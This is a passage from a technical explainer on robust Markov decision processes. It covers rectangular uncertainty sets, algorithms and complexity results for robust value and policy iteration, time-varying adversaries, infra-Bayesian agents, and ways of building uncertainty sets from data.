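and no value of $p$ in between is worse for the agent than both extremes. Each deterministic policy guarantees nothing, because the adversary can make its one action fail every time. As $x$ rises, the first return falls and the second rises, so the best guarantee is where they are equal. This gives $x^2+2x-2=0$, so $x=\sqrt{3}-1\approx 0.732$, with a guaranteed return of about 0.845. If the set were sa-rectangular, with a separate $p$ for each action, the adversary could make both actions fail and every policy would guarantee zero.

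An sa-rectangular set can make a policy too cautious because it allows the worst transition probabilities for every action at once, even if a shared cause makes that combination impossible. Ho and colleagues report that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies, for example when the designer estimates the set from data.

If the s-rectangular set is closed, bounded and convex, the best policy may need to randomize but doesn't need memory. Memory helped in Grand-Clément's earlier example, where one of two actions always led to the good state, but that set had only two kernels and was not convex. If the designer adds the mixtures of those two kernels, the adversary can choose one in which each action leads to the good state half the time. Every policy then earns 2.37, the most that a policy without memory could guarantee before. Adding the mixtures can therefore make the problem easier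 to solve while removing the benefit of learning about the environment.

### Fast updates

Each sweep of robust value iteration solves a small optimization problem for every state. For sa-rectangular L1 sets, this takes little more computation than an ordinary update. The algorithm sorts the states by value once per sweep. Then, in each row of the transition matrix, it moves probability from the highest-value states to the lowest-value state until the L1 distance from the original row reaches the radius.

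For s-rectangular sets, the maximum and the minimum have to be solved together. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used general-purpose commercial software for each update, an approach that Ho and colleagues consider suitable mainly for small problems.

A faster approach is to guess the answer and calculate how much probability the adversary would have to move to reach it. Suppose the guess at the junction is 7.25. Lowering the sharp turn from 8.0 to 7.25 requires moving 0.075 of probability, and lowering the wide turn from 7.5 to 7.25 requires moving 0.025. The total is 0.1, exactly the adversary's limit, so 7.25 is correct. A lower guess would require moving more than 0.1 and a higher one less, so the computer can find the answer by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses bisection for s-rectangular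 L1 sets. For sa-rectangular sets, it uses a homotopy method, which follows the worst-case row as the radius grows from zero.

Ho and colleagues extend this approach to L2 sets and to sets based on divergences, which compare the ratios of probabilities instead of their differences. They reduce each update to a few simpler problems, each of which is to find the smallest change to a row that lowers an action's value to a given level. Their algorithms solved such problems several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and for L1 sets their time complexity is an order of magnitude better than the homotopy method's. They conclude that solving these robust MDPs often takes only a logarithmic factor longer than solving ordinary ones.

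For L1 and L∞ sets, Kumar and colleagues replace the search with formulas (L∞ distance is the largest change in any single entry). With these formulas, robust value iteration takes about as much computation as ordinary value iteration, but only for small radii. They also correct a fault in earlier work by Derman and colleagues, whose sets included rows that did not sum to 1. An adversary that can choose such rows can do more damage than any real environment, so the resulting policy may be needlessly cautious.

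### The cost of an exact answer

Robust value iteration only approaches the optimal worst-case values, but robust policy iteration can compute them exactly when the uncertainty sets are sa-rectangular and polyhedral, such as L1 and L∞ sets. It starts with any deterministic policy and solves the adversary's MDP to find that policy's worst-case values. It then switches each state to the action with the best worst-case value under those estimates, and repeats both steps until the values stop improving.

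Zhong and Ye (2026) prove in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this takes at most $(A-S)\,T_\gamma$ policy updates. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of state-action pairs, and $T_\gamma$ is the smallest whole number $k$ for which $\gamma^k<(1-\gamma)/2$. Until the policy is optimal, every block of $T_\gamma$ updates permanently rules out at least one inferior action in some state, and there are at most $A-S$ such actions. With 100 states and four actions in each, the limit is 8,700 updates at $\gamma=0.9$ and 158,400 at $\gamma=0.99$.

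The total cost also depends on how hard it is to find each policy's worst-case values. Computer scientists call an algorithm polynomial if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the input, including the number of digits in the data. A strongly polynomial algorithm also needs a number of arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on the number of digits. Several results in 2026 settled which sa-rectangular problems have such algorithms when the discount factor is fixed:

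- Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for L∞ sets.
- *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that it is polynomial for all flat-sided convex sets if a linear program evaluates each policy. (A linear program optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints.)
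- Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, added a strongly polynomial bound for L1 sets, along with hardness results for L$_p$ sets with whole numbers $p$ above 1.
- Zhong and Ye improved the L1 and L∞ bounds and added weighted L1 sets and Wasserstein sets, in which moving probability between distant states uses more of the budget.

With a fixed number of actions per state, Zhong and Ye's upper bounds on computation grow as $S^5$ for L1 sets and $S^8$ for Wasserstein sets, where $S$ is the number of states. Doubling the number of states could therefore multiply the computation by 32 or 256, respectively. A designer who can accept a small error can use value iteration instead.

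Zhong and Ye also express the problem as a single linear program, as has long been possible for ordinary MDPs. The direct formulation is not linear because it multiplies two unknowns, the adversary's probabilities and the state values. Grand-Clément describes a linear program that avoids this by including a separate copy of the variables for every deterministic policy, but 100 states with four actions each would need $4^{100}$ copies. Zhong and Ye instead write the successive steps of policy iteration into one program. At a fixed discount factor, its size grows polynomially, and its solutions give the optimal values and all the optimal policies that depend only on the current state.

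If the discount factor is part of the input and can be arbitrarily close to 1, an equally compact linear program would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, a class of two-player games. Finding such an algorithm is a longstanding open problem. A strongly polynomial algorithm for every flat-sided sa-rectangular set would also settle whether linear programming has one, a question on Smale's 1998 list of open problems in mathematics. For s-rectangular sets, the answer can be an irrational probability such as $\sqrt{3}-1$. A linear program with rational data that has an optimal solution always has a rational one, so no such program can give this probability directly. Robust value iteration can still approximate it to any desired accuracy.

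## Uncertainty that links states or changes over time

So far, the adversary has fixed one kernel before the agent starts and chosen each state's probabilities separately. Both assumptions can fail in real environments. A floor can get wet and dry out again during a shift, and two aisles with the same flooring share one skid probability. Letting the kernel change over time often makes the problem easier to solve, but can also remove the agent's reason to learn. Linking the states usually makes the problem much harder.

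### When the adversary chooses

A static adversary knows the policy and chooses one transition kernel for all time steps, while a time-varying adversary chooses again at every step. Grand-Clément classifies time-varying adversaries by whether they see the agent's state and action, only its state, or neither before choosing.

Grand-Clément's earlier example shows how much this matters. Its two possible kernels differ only in which of two actions leads to the good state. The agent has to return to the start before it can choose again, so it can earn a reward only on every second step.

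At $\gamma=0.9$, tossing a fair coin every time guarantees

$$\tfrac12\left(\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\cdots\right)=\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma^2)}\approx 2.37.$$

If the kernel is fixed, learning from the first toss guarantees

$$\tfrac12\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\cdots\approx 4.29.$$

If the adversary can switch kernels at every step, it can use one kernel for the agent's first choice and the other from then on. An agent that relies on its first observation is then wrong every time afterwards and earns only 0.45. Tossing a coin for every choice still earns 2.37, and no policy guarantees more. If the adversary also sees each action before choosing a kernel, it can send the agent to the bad state whatever the agent does.

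| Adversary | Coin every time | Learn from first transition | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes one kernel | 2.37 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Switches, sees only the state | 2.37 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
| Switches, sees state and action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning doesn't help the agent against the switching adversaries because their past choices don't limit their next ones. Grand-Clément proves that if a time-varying adversary sees the current state, there is always an optimal policy without memory, even when the uncertainty set is not rectangular. With the shared flooring, for example, the adversary can set the skid probability to 0.1 while the robot is in one aisle and to 0.3 when it enters the other. Over time it can combine rows from different kernels, so the agent in effect faces the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original one. If the adversary also sees the action, the agent faces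 the smallest sa-rectangular set. Robust value iteration can then find the best policy.

An adversary that must pick before seeing the state has less freedom, but it can still gain by switching kernels over time. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and one action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One kernel sends the agent to the first state from anywhere, the other sends it to the second, and the adversary may also mix the two. At $\gamma=0.9$, the agent's return under the worst fixed mixture is about 4.99. If the adversary instead alternates between the kernels so that the agent moves at every step, the agent earns nothing. In general, this adversary has to act on its beliefs about where the agent is, and the agent's best policy may have to change with time.

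### When learning pays

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) examines 36 combinations of agent and rectangular adversary. Each side may use the whole history, only the current state and the time, or only the current state. The combinations also vary in the type of rectangularity, whether the uncertainty set is convex, and whether the agent may randomize. In 31 of them, the robust Bellman equation always gives the best guarantee. Wang and colleagues construct counterexamples for the other five, where the agent can base its choices on more information than the adversary can. They advise looking for such counterexamples by thinking of the agent as a learner that experiments to find out what the adversary has chosen.

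An agent can sometimes improve its worst-case guarantee just by keeping track of time. Suppose the agent in the two-kernel example cannot randomize and the kernel is fixed. If it always picks the same action, it guarantees zero, which is also the value the robust Bellman equation gives for deterministic choices. If it alternates between the actions, it is right every other time under either kernel, which guarantees about 2.12.

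The choice of adversary depends on the application. Wang and colleagues recommend a static adversary if the real environment is an MDP with the same states and actions as the simulator but different probabilities. For this case, they construct a learning policy that approaches the best guarantee as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If hidden variables affect the real system, its behaviour will seem to depend on the past, so they suggest an adversary that can use the whole history. In the warehouse, worn flooring fits the static model and spills fit the time-varying one. If the designer assumes spills when the floor is only worn, the robot loses whatever it could have gained by learning.

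### One parameter, two states

The robust Bellman operator treats each state separately, so it doesn't account for hedging between states. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the agent makes one decision and then stops. An unknown parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, affects two possible starting states. In state 1, the agent's best action earns $1-p$ on average. In state 2, it can play safe and earn 0, or gamble and earn $2p-1$.

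If the agent is sure to start in state 2, it should play safe, since gambling could lose 1. But suppose it is equally likely to start in either state. The adversary must use the same $p$ in both, and a low $p$ that ruins the gamble also makes state 1 pay well. If the agent gambles half the time in state 2, its average return is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

for every $p$. Always playing safe in state 2 guarantees only 0, and so does always gambling. The best action in state 2 therefore depends on the chance that the agent might have started in state 1. The robust Bellman operator lets the adversary pick a different $p$ in each state, so it recommends playing safe and reports a guarantee of 0.

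Links between states are also the reason why finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors. It relies on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. No known algorithm solves this problem quickly for all large networks. The proof turns a network of $n$ nodes into a robust MDP:

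1. Each node becomes a state with a single action, so the agent has nothing to decide.
2. The adversary chooses transition probabilities along the network's links. The probabilities leaving each state must sum to 1, and so must the probabilities entering it.
3. The agent starts at one node and earns 1 whenever it is there and 0 elsewhere, so the adversary tries to keep it away.

The rule about entering probabilities links the states. Without it, the set would be rectangular, and the adversary could often trap the agent in a loop that never returns to the start. The rule ensures that the agent gets back within $n$ steps on average, so its return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, or about 1.54 for ten nodes at $\gamma=0.9$. The return is this low only if the agent takes exactly $n$ steps to get back every time, and the adversary can arrange that only if the network has a round trip through every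 node. An algorithm that could always determine whether the worst-case return equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

### Factor sets

Some sets link states and can still be solved efficiently under certain conditions. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, study sets in which every row of the kernel is a mixture of the same $r$ factors:

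$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^i,\qquad w^i\in\mathcal{W}^i.$$

Each factor $w^i$ is a probability distribution over next states. The designer knows the nonnegative weights $u_{sa}(i)$, which sum to 1 for each state-action pair. The adversary picks each factor separately from its own set $\mathcal{W}^i$. Goyal and Grand-Clement call an uncertainty set with this structure r-rectangular.

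Suppose a patient's disease either goes into remission or progresses, and the designer knows how likely each outcome is under every treatment, but not exactly how patients fare after each outcome. An adversary that makes progression more harmful makes every treatment worse in proportion to how often it leads to progression. Remission and progression are the two factors in this example. If there were only one factor, all rows of the transition matrix would have to be identical, so the adversary couldn't choose separately in each state.

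If rewards depend only on the current state and action, these sets are as easy to handle as sa-rectangular ones. Grand-Clément shows why by adding an extra state for each factor. After choosing an action, the agent moves to the state for factor $i$ with the known probability $u_{sa}(i)$, and the adversary then chooses that factor's distribution over next states. It chooses separately for each factor, so the enlarged problem is sa-rectangular, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

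This can fail if rewards also depend on the next state, because the worst choice of a factor may then differ from state to state. Grand-Clément gives an example with one factor, two states and two actions. At $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy without memory guarantees a return of about −3.33, while a policy that learns from an early transition guarantees about −2.66. With such rewards, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard.

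Goyal and Grand-Clément proposed factor sets as a less conservative alternative to s-rectangular sets. In their numerical experiments, policies based on factor sets had higher returns than policies based on s-rectangular sets, both in the worst case and under the nominal model. The links between states can't explain this improvement. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that when rewards don't depend on the next state, replacing a factor set with the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it leaves the worst-case return of every memoryless policy unchanged. The advantage must therefore come from comparing the factor sets with other, less favourable rectangular sets. Factor sets may still be a good way to choose a rectangular set.

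### Why rectangularity is hard to avoid

Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that only rectangular sets are compatible with dynamic programming (value iteration and similar methods) for all rewards. In 2026 Grand-Clément extended this result to sets that are not convex. For such a set, the condition applies to the convex hull, which consists of the set's members and all their mixtures. The robust Bellman operator always gives the best guarantee against the hull only if the hull is s-rectangular.

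The proof depends on whether one kernel can be the worst in every state at once. If the hull is s-rectangular, then for any costs assigned to the transitions, some kernel in the set is among the worst in every state. The two-state example fails this test because the adversary's best choice is $p=1$ in state 1 and $p=0$ in state 2.

The set need not be rectangular. For example, if two unknown probabilities are the coordinates of a point, the four corners of the unit square form a rectangular set. Adding the centre makes the set non-rectangular, because it then contains (½, ½) and (0, 0) but not (0, ½). But the adversary never needs the centre, because some corner is always at least as bad for the agent.

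The two-kernel example also has an s-rectangular hull, so dynamic programming finds the best guarantee against the hull. It does not find the higher guarantee that learning offers against the two original kernels. Some other models link states by limiting how many can deviate from the nominal model. Dynamic programming works for these models only if the agent can observe the adversary's past choices.

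### Searching for a policy directly

A designer can also start with some policy and improve it in small steps, without dynamic programming. Each step finds the worst kernel for the current policy and adjusts the action probabilities to do better under that kernel. Finding the worst kernel is easy if the uncertainty set is a short list. Policy-gradient methods for neural networks make the same kind of small adjustments.

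Several papers claimed that this procedure comes close to the best policy for any closed and bounded uncertainty set. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that these claims are wrong, including one from an earlier paper of Kitamura's. Its counterexample has three states, two actions and two kernels, and the agent tries to minimize cost. Always choosing action 1 has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always choosing action 2 has a worst-case cost of 0.505. But any small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so a search that starts there and takes small enough steps stays near it.

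A better search method can't solve the problem in general. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, for finite lists of kernels, it is NP-hard to find a policy whose worst-case cost is within $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$ of the best. At $\gamma=0.9$, this margin is about 3.6, while the highest possible cost is 10. The hard part is choosing the policy, since the worst-case cost of any given policy is easy to calculate.

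The search can get stuck when several kernels are equally bad for the current policy and require conflicting changes to it. Kitamura and colleagues show that the search succeeds if every policy has only one worst kernel. It also succeeds if one of the worst kernels gives the highest future cost for every state and action, as happens with sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets. Both results assume that the agent has some chance of starting in each state. The question remains open for s-rectangular sets, although they conjecture that the search succeeds there too.

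### Infra-Bayesian agents

A worst-case agent that learns also needs a way to update its beliefs without undoing its plans. In the two-state example, the agent plans to gamble half the time if it starts in state 2. If it does start there and recalculates the worst case from state 2, it will play safe and lose the benefit of the hedge.

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, has an update rule that avoids this. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working version for simple problems. Their agent keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a probability distribution $\mu$ over possible histories, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. Under one hypothesis, a policy with return $f$ has the value

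$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b.$$

The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over all the hypotheses. When it observes something, it rules out the histories that didn't happen but adds their expected return to $b$. It then rescales all the hypotheses together, which doesn't change its choice. In the two-state example, an agent in state 2 has an offset of $\tfrac12(1-p)$, the amount state 1 would have contributed, so it still prefers to gamble half the time.

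The agent can take a weighted average over some possibilities and assume the worst about others to which it can't assign probabilities (Knightian uncertainty). If it has only one hypothesis, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent. When Aryal and colleagues tested both on four bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" with unknown chances of a reward, the two agents' results matched exactly.

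In another test, the chances of a reward could change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, whose lowest possible chance is higher, and would do so even after arm 1 had given more rewards for a long time. Its average regret per step can't exceed 0.3, whereas always choosing arm 1 could lead to an average regret of up to 0.5. This is only weak evidence against Bayesian agents, because Aryal and colleagues used Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities for the comparison. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

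They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. A predictor puts a reward of 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and an open box always contains 1. The agent chose optimally, taking only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below. The agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy, so the experiment tested how it evaluates policies and involved no learning.

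The trap experiments did involve learning, because the agent didn't know which of two arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which did so with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gave this reward more often could also give a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm gave the reward more often but assumed the worst about whether the world was risky. Regret in the table is the expected reward lost over a whole run, compared with an agent that knew the world from the start.

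| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution led to high regret. Its regret of 39.6 in a safe world is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times. The comparison leaves out Bayesian agents with less extreme priors. Since a catastrophe loses 1,000 points and the better arm gains only 0.4 per pull, such an agent could avoid the trap without being nearly certain that it existed.

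All these problems are stateless, meaning that an action never changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work, so their experiments don't show how an infra-Bayesian agent would perform in a robust MDP.

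## Building uncertainty sets from data

To set up a robust MDP, the designer must build a set of kernels around the estimate $\hat P$. The real kernel can differ from the estimate because of sampling error, since a hundred recorded turns can't determine a skid probability exactly. The robot may also work in a different environment from the one that produced the recordings. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, mention limited data, simulator errors, environments that change over time and adversarial interference.

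More data reduce sampling error, but they don't reduce a real difference between the conditions where the data were collected and those where the policy will be used. Suppose the designer records turns in summer, and the true winter probabilities are an L1 distance of 0.2 from the true summer ones. More summer data bring the estimate closer to the summer probabilities but leave it about 0.2 from the winter ones. If a radius of $r$ covers the sampling error, the designer needs $r+0.2$ to cover winter as well. The designer can't estimate the 0.2 from summer data, so it has to come from winter measurements or an engineer's judgement.

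Sampling error does harm even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the designer picks the action with the higher estimate, that estimate will be too high three times out of four, and will overstate the action's value by half a point on average. Ou and Bi (2024) call this the optimizer's curse in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* and add that in sequential problems the error persists over the whole planning period.

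### What each shape permits

Most sets fix a nominal row $\hat p$ of next-state probabilities and admit every row $p$ that is close enough to it. They differ in how they measure closeness:

- Intervals give each probability its own lower and upper limit.
- An L1 ball limits $\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|$. Many papers use the total variation distance, which is half of this.
- A chi-square ball limits $\sum_i(p_i-\hat p_i)^2/\hat p_i$.
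- A Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball limits $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/\hat p_i)$.
- A Wasserstein ball limits the cost of turning one row into the other, where moving probability costs the amount moved times the distance between the two states.

The sharp turn from the earlier junction example shows how the sets differ in practice. Its nominal probabilities are 0.7 for a clear aisle worth 10, 0.2 for a crowded aisle worth 5 and 0.1 for a stall worth 0, which gives a nominal value of 8.0. The radii below are chosen so that the worst case in every set has a value of 7.0. The last column adds a fourth outcome, a fall worth −50, which never happened in the data and so has a nominal probability of zero. For the Wasserstein ball, the first three outcomes are at distance 1 from one another, and the fall is at distance 4 from each of them.

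| Set | Limit | Worst-case value | With a possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | ±0.1 on each probability | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| L1 ball | 0.2 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Chi-square ball | 0.091 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| KL ball | 0.040 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The chi-square and KL balls exclude the fall because both divergences compare probabilities by their ratio, so no finite budget can add a transition whose nominal probability is zero. Lu, Chen and Si (2026) also note in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that sets based on these divergences contain only transitions that are possible under the nominal kernel, while total variation and Wasserstein sets can contain others. The L1 adversary moves 0.1 of probability from the clear aisle straight to the fall. The Wasserstein adversary can move only 0.025 because the fall is far away. With intervals,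 the designer decides whether to allow the fall, and setting its interval to exactly zero would bring the value back to 7.0.

Whether to allow unseen transitions depends on whether they are impossible or just rare. Allowing physically impossible transitions, such as a jump across the warehouse, makes the policy needlessly cautious. But a fall with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 recorded turns, and a KL ball around the observed frequencies would then exclude it, whatever the ball's radius. If the designer knows the map of the warehouse, an L1 ball restricted to physically possible transitions avoids both problems.

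With a large enough radius, the ratio-based sets also let the adversary move all the probability to a single outcome. For a KL set, this takes a radius of $\log(1/\hat p_i)$, where $\hat p_i$ is the outcome's nominal probability. The stall has nominal probability 0.1, so a radius of $\log 10\approx 2.3$ lets the adversary make the robot stall every time.

Intervals are the oldest of these sets. Suilen and colleagues trace robust MDPs back to at least interval Markov chains, which come from formal verification, and bounded-parameter MDPs, which come from AI. Ou and Bi think such models tend to produce overly cautious policies because they can represent statistical uncertainty poorly. Bounding each estimate separately allows several to take their worst values at once, which is unlikely if the errors are random.

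### A radius from the sample size

For sampling error, the designer can calculate the radius. A widely used bound on L1 distance comes from a 2003 report by Tsachy Weissman and coauthors. It follows from three facts:

1. The L1 distance between the observed frequencies $\hat p$ and the true probabilities $p$ is twice the largest amount by which $\hat p$ exceeds $p$ on any group of next states.
2. For one fixed group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of exceeding the true probability by $t$ or more after $n$ samples to $e^{-2nt^2}$.
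3. With $S$ possible next states there are $2^S-2$ groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states, for which the frequency is always exact.

An L1 distance of $r$ requires an excess of $r/2$ on some group. Adding up the chances for all the groups gives

$$\Pr\left(\|\hat p-p\|_1\ge r\right)\ \le\ (2^S-2)\,e^{-nr^2/2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$, the acceptable chance of error, and solving for $r$ gives

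$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^S-2}{\delta}}.$$

With five possible next states and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.36 after 100 samples and 0.036 after 10,000. If the values of the next states span 10 points, the adversary can lower an action's value by up to 1.8 points after 100 samples and 0.18 after 10,000.

This covers a single state-action pair, and a robust MDP needs every row to be right at once. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the usual correction, which splits $\delta$ equally among all $SA$ pairs, where $A$ is the number of actions in each state:

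$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 state-action pairs. If each pair has only five possible next states, so that $2^5$ replaces $2^S$, the radius after 100 samples per pair rises from 0.36 to 0.50. If any of the 100 states could come next, it rises to 1.25, where the maximum distance between two distributions is 2. Reducing the radius to 0.36 in this case would take about 1,200 samples per pair.

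The large term, $2^S$, comes from guarding against every possible group of states. Petrik and Russell show that if the designer knew the order of the states by value, only $S$ groups (the best state, the best two, and so on) would matter. Replacing $2^S$ with $S$ reduces the radius from 1.25 to 0.52. The order is usually not known in advance, and Petrik and Russell use this smaller set mainly to show the limits of such bounds.

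Better inequalities also help. In *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018) improve a standard bound on the KL divergence between observed and true distributions, especially when there are many outcomes, and use the result to tighten L1 bounds.

### A guarantee without the true kernel

A confidence set contains the true kernel with probability $1-\delta$, so its worst-case return is a valid lower bound on the true return with at least that probability. But the designer usually wants only the lower bound. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, aim for it directly with the percentile criterion. They treat the kernel as random, with a probability distribution that reflects the data, and look for the policy with the highest return $y$ that they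 can promise with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{such that}\quad \Pr_P\left[R(\pi,P)\ge y\right]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over kernels, not runs, so a 95% guarantee doesn't mean that 95% of runs will earn at least $y$.

Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard in general. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Delage and Mannor found an approximation that improves with more observations, and an efficient exact method for known transitions and uncertain rewards with a Gaussian prior. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) takes the more common approach and uses a robust MDP as a tractable approximation. The worst-case return then serves as $y$, and the difficulty is finding an uncertainty set that gives a valid $y$ without making it needlessly low.

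*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of how low the worst-case return over an uncertainty set can be. An agent makes one transition to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The designer's beliefs about the three probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over probabilities) with parameters 10, 10 and 1, whose mean is (10/21, 10/21, 1/21). The average return is about 0.19. An L1 ball that contains the true probabilities with 80% probability has a radius of 0.277, and the worst return in it is 0.025.

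The true 80% guarantee is about 0.15, six times as high. The return is $0.25-1.25\,p_3$, where $p_3$ is the probability of the bad state, and the designer believes with 80% probability that $p_3$ is below 0.077. An L1 ball of radius 0.06 around the mean is enough to give this guarantee, even though it contains the true row less than a quarter of the time. It usually misses because the probabilities of the two good states differ from the expected ones, and those errors don't affect the return when both states give the same reward.

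Petrik and Russell prove a general version of this for sa-rectangular sets. Let $\hat v$ be the worst-case values of a policy $\pi$, and let $p^*$ be the true row for a state and the action that $\pi$ takes there. The values are safe if, in every state,

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\hat v(s')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p^*(s')\,\hat v(s').$$

If this holds, updating $\hat v$ once with the true kernel can't lower any value. Later updates can't either, and they approach the policy's true values, so the true values are at least $\hat v$. The condition requires some row in the set to be at least as bad as $p^*$ for this one $\hat v$. Having $p^*$ itself in the set is sufficient but not necessary.

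A confidence set gives a bound that is valid simultaneously for every policy and every value function, including those that no solution would produce.

### Bayesian sets

Petrik and Russell compare two ways to build sets from a posterior, the distribution over kernels given prior beliefs and the data. One is a Bayesian credible set, an L1 ball around the posterior mean that is just large enough to contain the true row with the required probability. To choose the radius, the method samples many rows from the posterior, measures their distances from the mean and takes the smallest radius that covers the required fraction of them. An informative prior can make this radius much smaller than a distribution-free one.

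Their second method, robustification with sensible value functions (RSVF), fits the set to the values that matter:

1. Draw sample kernels from the posterior. Petrik and Russell draw 1,000 rows for each state-action pair.
2. Start with a guess at the value function. For each pair, calculate the expected next value under every sampled row, and find the level that all but a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of the samples exceed.
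3. Find the smallest L1 ball that includes a row at or below this level.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a new value function.
5. If the balls are also safe for the new value function, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and repeat, choosing balls that are safe for every function on the list.

The procedure may never stop. The implementation in the conference version of Russel and Petrik's paper switches to credible sets after 100 rounds.

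The first test used a single transition to five states with values from 1 to 5, a uniform prior and 200 simulated datasets of each size. At 95% confidence, an efficient method's guaranteed return should exceed the true return about 5% of the time. This happened 5% of the time with RSVF and never with the credible sets or the distribution-free sets, so both were more conservative than the target required. Solving the problem with the posterior mean alone gave estimates closest to the true returns, but with no meaningful guarantee.

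The results on complete MDPs were more mixed. On RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, credible sets improved only slightly on distribution-free ones because the prior held little information, while RSVF improved on both by much more. On a model of pest control, where a manager decides when to treat a growing population, an informative prior helped the credible sets, and RSVF again did better. But no robust method's guaranteed return ever exceeded the true return on either problem, so even RSVF was too conservative. This is probably due in part to the correction for many state-action pairs. The pest model has 20 states and two actions, so a 10% chance of error overall leaves 0.25% for each pair, even though errors for different pairs can partly cancel in the return.

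These guarantees depend on the quality of the prior. In the single-transition tests, Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the methods used, which is the most favourable case. The RSVF argument also requires $\hat v$ to be fixed once the data are known. In the frequentist view, the true kernel is fixed and the data are random, so $\hat v$ is random too, and Russel and Petrik state that their method doesn't work in that setting. A designer without a credible prior still needs a confidence set.

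### Uncertainty about a distribution over kernels

A designer often knows more than a set but less than a full distribution. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, model this by treating the kernel as a random draw from a distribution $\mu$, and assuming only that $\mu$ belongs to some family $\mathcal M$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb E_{P\sim\mu}\left[R(\pi,P)\right].$$

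If $\mathcal M$ contains one distribution, the objective is the average-case objective. If it contains every distribution over an uncertainty set, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst kernel, so the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. Between these extremes, the designer can use whatever probabilities the evidence supports.

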